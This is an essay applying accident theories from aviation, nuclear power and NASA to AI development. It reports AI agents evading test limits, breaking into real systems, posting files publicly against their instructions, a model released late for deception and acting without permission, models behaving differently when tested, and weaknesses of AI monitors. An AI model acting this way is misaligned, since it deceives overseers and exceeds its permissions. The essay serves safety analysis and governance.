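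The other accounts have similar problems. If an investigation finds a large mistake, a supporter of Perrow can say the accident was not a system accident. If a high-reliability organisation has a disaster, a supporter of high-reliability theory can say it had stopped following the right practices. Perrow himself notes that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident but do not visit plants that have the same conditions and have had no accident.

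Dekker and Pitzer associate models of this kind with the popular belief that minor incidents and fatal accidents have the same causes, so reducing the first will reduce the second. They cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which fewer reported incidents went with a higher fatality rate, a correlation of −0.82. This is evidence against using a low incident count as proof of safety, but it does not show that the causes differ, because a workplace can also lower its count by discouraging reporting.

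More recent evidence is relevant to some of the theories' premises but does not show which theory is right. In a 2025 Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided performance declined after they began using AI. If AI caused the decline, adding one layer of defence weakened another, as both Perrow and critics of the Swiss cheese model would expect.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that closer examination of major disasters reveals hazards that people knew about but did not act on, for social, political and economic reasons. This describes Challenger well and Chernobyl in part, but it describes Wetterhahn's accident badly because nobody had tested the glove. The paper also does not count the warnings that people ignored without harm.

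All these theories long predate the 2026 incidents at AI companies, but nearly every one can explain them. Reason's followers can point to filters and monitors that the companies had left out. Rasmussen's can point to Anthropic, which was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. On Leveson's account, the OpenAI leaders who restarted the tests had a wrong mental model because the warning from May never reached them. Perrow's theory fits the agents' unexpected use of a shared software store, but not the incidents at Anthropic, which a check of the network connection could have prevented. To find out which theory is most useful, researchers would have to use each one to predict which laboratories will have the most incidents per test run, then count the incidents.

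## How far the lessons apply to advanced AI

Safety scientists developed their theories by studying machines such as reactors and aircraft, which do not pursue tasks of their own or behave differently because someone is testing them. Advanced AI systems can do both, so people disagree about how much AI developers can learn from older industries. The six conditions for control are a useful starting point because events of 2025 and 2026 are relevant to each of them.

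### What developers know about their models

The physicists at Los Alamos could explain why a ball of plutonium became critical. AI developers cannot explain a model's behaviour in comparable detail, because training sets billions of numbers inside it that nobody chose individually. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic followed some of the steps by which a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described carrying the one, as taught in school. Even for short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result.

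An agent may work for days, so developers rely heavily on its written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. But the addition example shows that a model's account of its work can differ from the computation behind it. OpenAI has also said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, has become harder to monitor.

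Developers may not need to fully explain how a model works to make it safer, since anaesthetists made their work safer without a settled theory of how their drugs act. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would carry on with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI could act on these results without knowing their cause. However, nearly every fatal error in anaesthesia cuts off the patient's oxygen, which anaesthetists can measure directly. AI developers have no single measurement that would reveal most kinds of dangerous behaviour.

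The tests are also barriers, and developers do not fully know their limits. Unlike an O-ring, a model may perform better because it is being tested. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports a warning from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left the company. He says the latest models may recognise a test, score well on it and then behave quite differently in real use. OpenAI's own guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests. Such tracking works best when a model mentions the test in its reasoning, so it becomes less reliable as the reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

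### Watching many agents at once

People have to see what agents are doing in time to stop them, but agents act faster than people can read. If 1,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds, they take 360,000 actions an hour, and a person who needs ten seconds to check each action can check only 360. OpenAI therefore uses other AI systems for most of the monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers. The first looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, the second examines its reasoning and use of tools, and the third reads whole transcripts and decides whether a person needs to step in.

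In September 2026, a configuration error let an OpenAI model reach the internet during training. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. Anthropic, by contrast, had taken months to notice that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

One quick response does not show how well people supervise agents in general, and the figures come from OpenAI. False alarms are another problem. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a monitor catches all ten but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless actions. Staff will then receive about 1,010 alerts a day, of which only about one in 100 will be real, so they will have good reason to expect the next one to be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but might miss some of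 the ten dangerous actions. Bainbridge argued, about automation in general, that people are poor at watching for something that rarely happens.

The problem may grow. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's concern that, as AI systems do more of the research on their successors, development could become too fast for people to understand or supervise.

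### Who decides, and under what pressure

At OpenAI, specialists advise the managers who make the decisions, much as they did at Thiokol before Challenger's last flight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, so the leaders have less freedom than Thiokol's managers had. But the arrangement helps only if warnings reach the advisers, and in July 2026 the leaders who restarted the security tests did not know what another team had noticed in May.

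The evidence on pressure is mixed. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "springs from one launch to the next" without enough care. Yet the company gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and twice paused training in 2026, even though a rival could gain from the delay. It made these decisions within months of the Hugging Face attack, while under intense public scrutiny. The US Navy's submarine programme grew complacent only after years of success, so it is too early to know whether OpenAI's caution will last.

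A company that stops alone may lose ground to competitors. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed that all developers agree on limits to how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the limit or how a developer would pass the check.

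### Do AI companies drift as NASA did?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the gradual acceptance of danger that Vaughan found at NASA. They draw four mechanisms from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX:

- Production pressure makes precautions look like obstacles, until the people urging caution have to prove that there is a danger.
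- Earlier successes give false assurance.
- Structural secrecy, another of Vaughan's terms, means that the division of work itself keeps warnings from the people who need them.
- Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate.

Barkett and colleagues' main example of weak oversight is the 737 MAX. In crashes in 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to faulty sensor data. During development, Boeing had given this software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor. Boeing employees had carried out much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and managers at the regulator had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Barkett and colleagues see the same weakness in AI companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

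The evidence is stronger for the historical accidents than for AI companies. The researchers chose disasters with unusually full records, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Many companies with tight schedules, good records and separate departments never have a disaster.

Barkett and colleagues rely mostly on published literature for their claims about AI companies. For instance, they claim that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA, citing a 2014 book, a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, a 2018 conference paper and a 2025 preprint. The first three predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show how a company now decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's failure to pass on the warning from May is much better evidence of structural secrecy. Barkett and colleagues discuss the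 Hugging Face attack, but mainly as proof that models can escape and do harm.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against applying these lessons to advanced AI. If OpenAI's managers had come to see deception in a model as normal, they would probably have released Astra. But nobody outside the company knows how much deception OpenAI had tolerated in earlier models.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun", because the full record of such a drift becomes available only after a disaster. Departures by safety researchers and changes to safety policies fit their theory, but they could also happen at companies that are learning. NASA could measure how deeply gas had eroded an O-ring, while AI developers often cannot tell whether odd behaviour is a warning. Barkett and colleagues also grant that the AI field is far more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing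 was at a similar stage, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to look at what prompts companies to revise their safety policies. They are probably learning if they revise them after new safety findings, and probably drifting if they do so after competitors' moves. The idea is useful, but nobody has yet carried it out in full. It could be hard to apply because a rival's new model may be both a competitive threat and a source of safety findings.

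### Can society learn from AI accidents?

Kroll and colleagues apply system safety to AI that is already in use. One of their examples is a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The model used past spending to measure how ill each patient was. American health care spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but had not seen that using spending would introduce it. The result would have been unfair even if every component had worked as specified. Kroll and colleagues conclude that a model's test scores cannot establish that the whole system around it is safe.

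They also reject the idea that AI needs an entirely new kind of safety thinking. Large internet companies keep complex, constantly changing software running by setting an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. Once a service has used up its budget, its engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Managers can usually override this, but they face some personal consequences if they do. As with a firm rule for abandoning an unstable landing approach, people decide what to do before they are under pressure.

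Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, along with speculation about future inventions. They think such talk draws attention away from harm in real systems. This may be true of some public debate, but their own method does not support excluding the subject. System safety begins by naming the losses people want to prevent, including losses that have never occurred, and losing control of AI could be one of them. System safety also studies interactions like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, which involved persistent agents, a shared software store and teams that did not exchange warnings.

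In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect familiar methods to work. They think AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give people time to learn from accidents. They distrust policies designed around one predicted catastrophe and prefer resilience: measures that limit damage from many causes, such as better computer security and incident reporting.

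The events of 2026 partly support them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, so ordinary security was useful against an unfamiliar attacker. But the agents were still being tested and no customer had adopted them, and slow adoption cannot protect the public from accidents that begin inside a developer's laboratory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more pessimistic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

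1. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail and correcting the faults.
2. They can do this with weak AI systems, because people survive the failures.
3. An AI system able to overpower humanity would be in a different situation from any weaker system its developers had tested, so methods that had worked before might fail.
4. If they failed, nobody would be left in a position to correct them.

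The history of other hazards supports the first premise. Processing plants became safer after a series of criticality accidents, none of which killed more than three people. Castle Bravo lends some support to the third premise, because its planners had misread the fallout from an earlier hydrogen bomb.

The argument is weaker if AI systems gain power gradually. Developers would then see partial failures, as they did in 2026, before a fatal one, and could slow down. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a capable system may behave well until it no longer has to, so good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety. Industrial accidents can't settle this disagreement, because reactors don't behave well in order to pass inspections.

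Narayanan and Kapoor's measures seem worth taking whichever side is right, because better security and earlier reports would reduce many lesser harms. Whether they are enough depends on how bad the worst accident could be, because society can learn by trial and error only from accidents it survives.

### Copies, tests and withdrawal

AI also differs from older technologies in ways that make control both harder and easier. Copies of a model share its faults, so if a company uses closely related models to do the work and to check it, the same fault could cause both to fail. But a developer that corrects a model can install the correction in every copy it controls, while an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one.

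AI developers also lack an equivalent of the narrow vessels that made uranium solution safer to handle, because no known law of nature guarantees what a model will do.

Developers can, however, test software thousands of times if the tests themselves are safe. Repeated testing gives useful but limited evidence. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure. A perfect score therefore cannot confidently rule out a failure rate slightly below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a day could fail hundreds of times daily. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

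Developers can also release a model in stages and withdraw it, whereas nobody could have called Challenger back once its boosters were burning. During limited internal use, OpenAI found failures in its long-running model that earlier tests had missed. But withdrawing a model does not undo what it has done. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a group of agents in April 2026 that were supposed to work only with local files. One of them put the files on the public internet so that the others could read them. Shutting down the agents would not have retrieved any copies that strangers had made. Developers also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that define it.

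### Safety cases

The remedies that AI developers have borrowed from other industries differ mainly in how much they leave to the developers' own judgement.

| Remedy | Status in late 2026 | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | In use at OpenAI | The developer |
| Embedded outside evaluators | OpenAI signed its first four agreements in November | The developer, though evaluators can publish findings within limits |
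| Voluntary incident reports | OpenAI began a new scheme in September | The developer |
| Incident reports required by law | In force in California | The state, which can impose fines |
| Audits required by law | Due to begin in Illinois in 2028 | Untested |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use it to explain why they consider a system safe enough. A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, whereas on the night before Challenger's last launch it fell on those who opposed launching.

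On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Among other things, its guidelines ask developers to stop rewarding models for cheating, keep records that nobody can alter, and set up alerts that pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model.

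By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process and requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It said its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. Mowshowitz doubts the guidelines would be enough but thinks following them fully would be a great improvement.

The company that writes a safety case also judges it, which is an obvious weakness. Thiokol, too, had a technical argument each time it accepted damage to the O-rings. Kroll and colleagues value safety cases because this method can make particular people responsible for challenging each claim. But they cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine or colleagues saw it as a formality. A critic also needs independence, information and some influence over the decision.

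### Outside evaluators

Outsiders could supply some of that independence. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

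Apollo's assessment comes closest to testing a safety case. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim matters most because, if models could plan subversion without leaving any trace in their reasoning, a lack of observed attempts would be much weaker evidence that they had made none.

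Critics say the access falls well short of Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

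This criticism is serious because outsiders may learn what to ask through casual contact. An evaluator who could speak only to approved people about an agreed subject might well have missed the warning of May 2026, as the company's own leaders did.

The terms for publishing have improved. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for about three weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they gave the company a 61-page report but could publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not cut material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

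These evaluators can embarrass OpenAI, but the published terms don't give them the power to stop a training run. In the US Navy's submarine programme, by contrast, a separate safety office can hold up a vessel's certification until someone fixes the problem.

### Incident reports and audits

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a scheme for disclosing incidents and used it to publish six it had not reported before. Researchers report unintended behaviour to the company's senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI says the industry has no common standard. A company that controls both the investigation and the disclosure can leave out findings it considers awkward, and outsiders may never learn of them.

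Barkett and colleagues recommend confidential, no-blame reports like those in aviation, and an independent investigator that publishes its findings in full. Collecting reports would not be enough by itself. Before the loss of Air France 447, other crews had reported similar failures, but the industry had not noticed how seldom crews used the procedure for such failures.

The law has started to take some decisions away from developers. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires them to report serious safety incidents to a state office and provides for fines, according to TensorFeed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California and European Union law. It deals mainly with released models and covers internal use in only some cases, although OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

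Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. Until then, developers' promises about outside assessment remain largely voluntary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write state laws, including SB 315, into federal law and then prevent states from setting their own rules. The audits would apply across the country if Congress kept them, but if it dropped or weakened them, states could no longer impose stronger requirements themselves.

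A legal duty would not make the audits independent, either. The law required Boeing to have the 737 MAX certified, but Boeing employees did much of the certification work. Few people outside the AI companies know enough to examine the most advanced models, so auditors may depend on the developers for information, tools and new staff. Illinois's audits will be a stronger check than OpenAI's current arrangements only if the auditors can choose what to examine and report what they find without the developer's permission.
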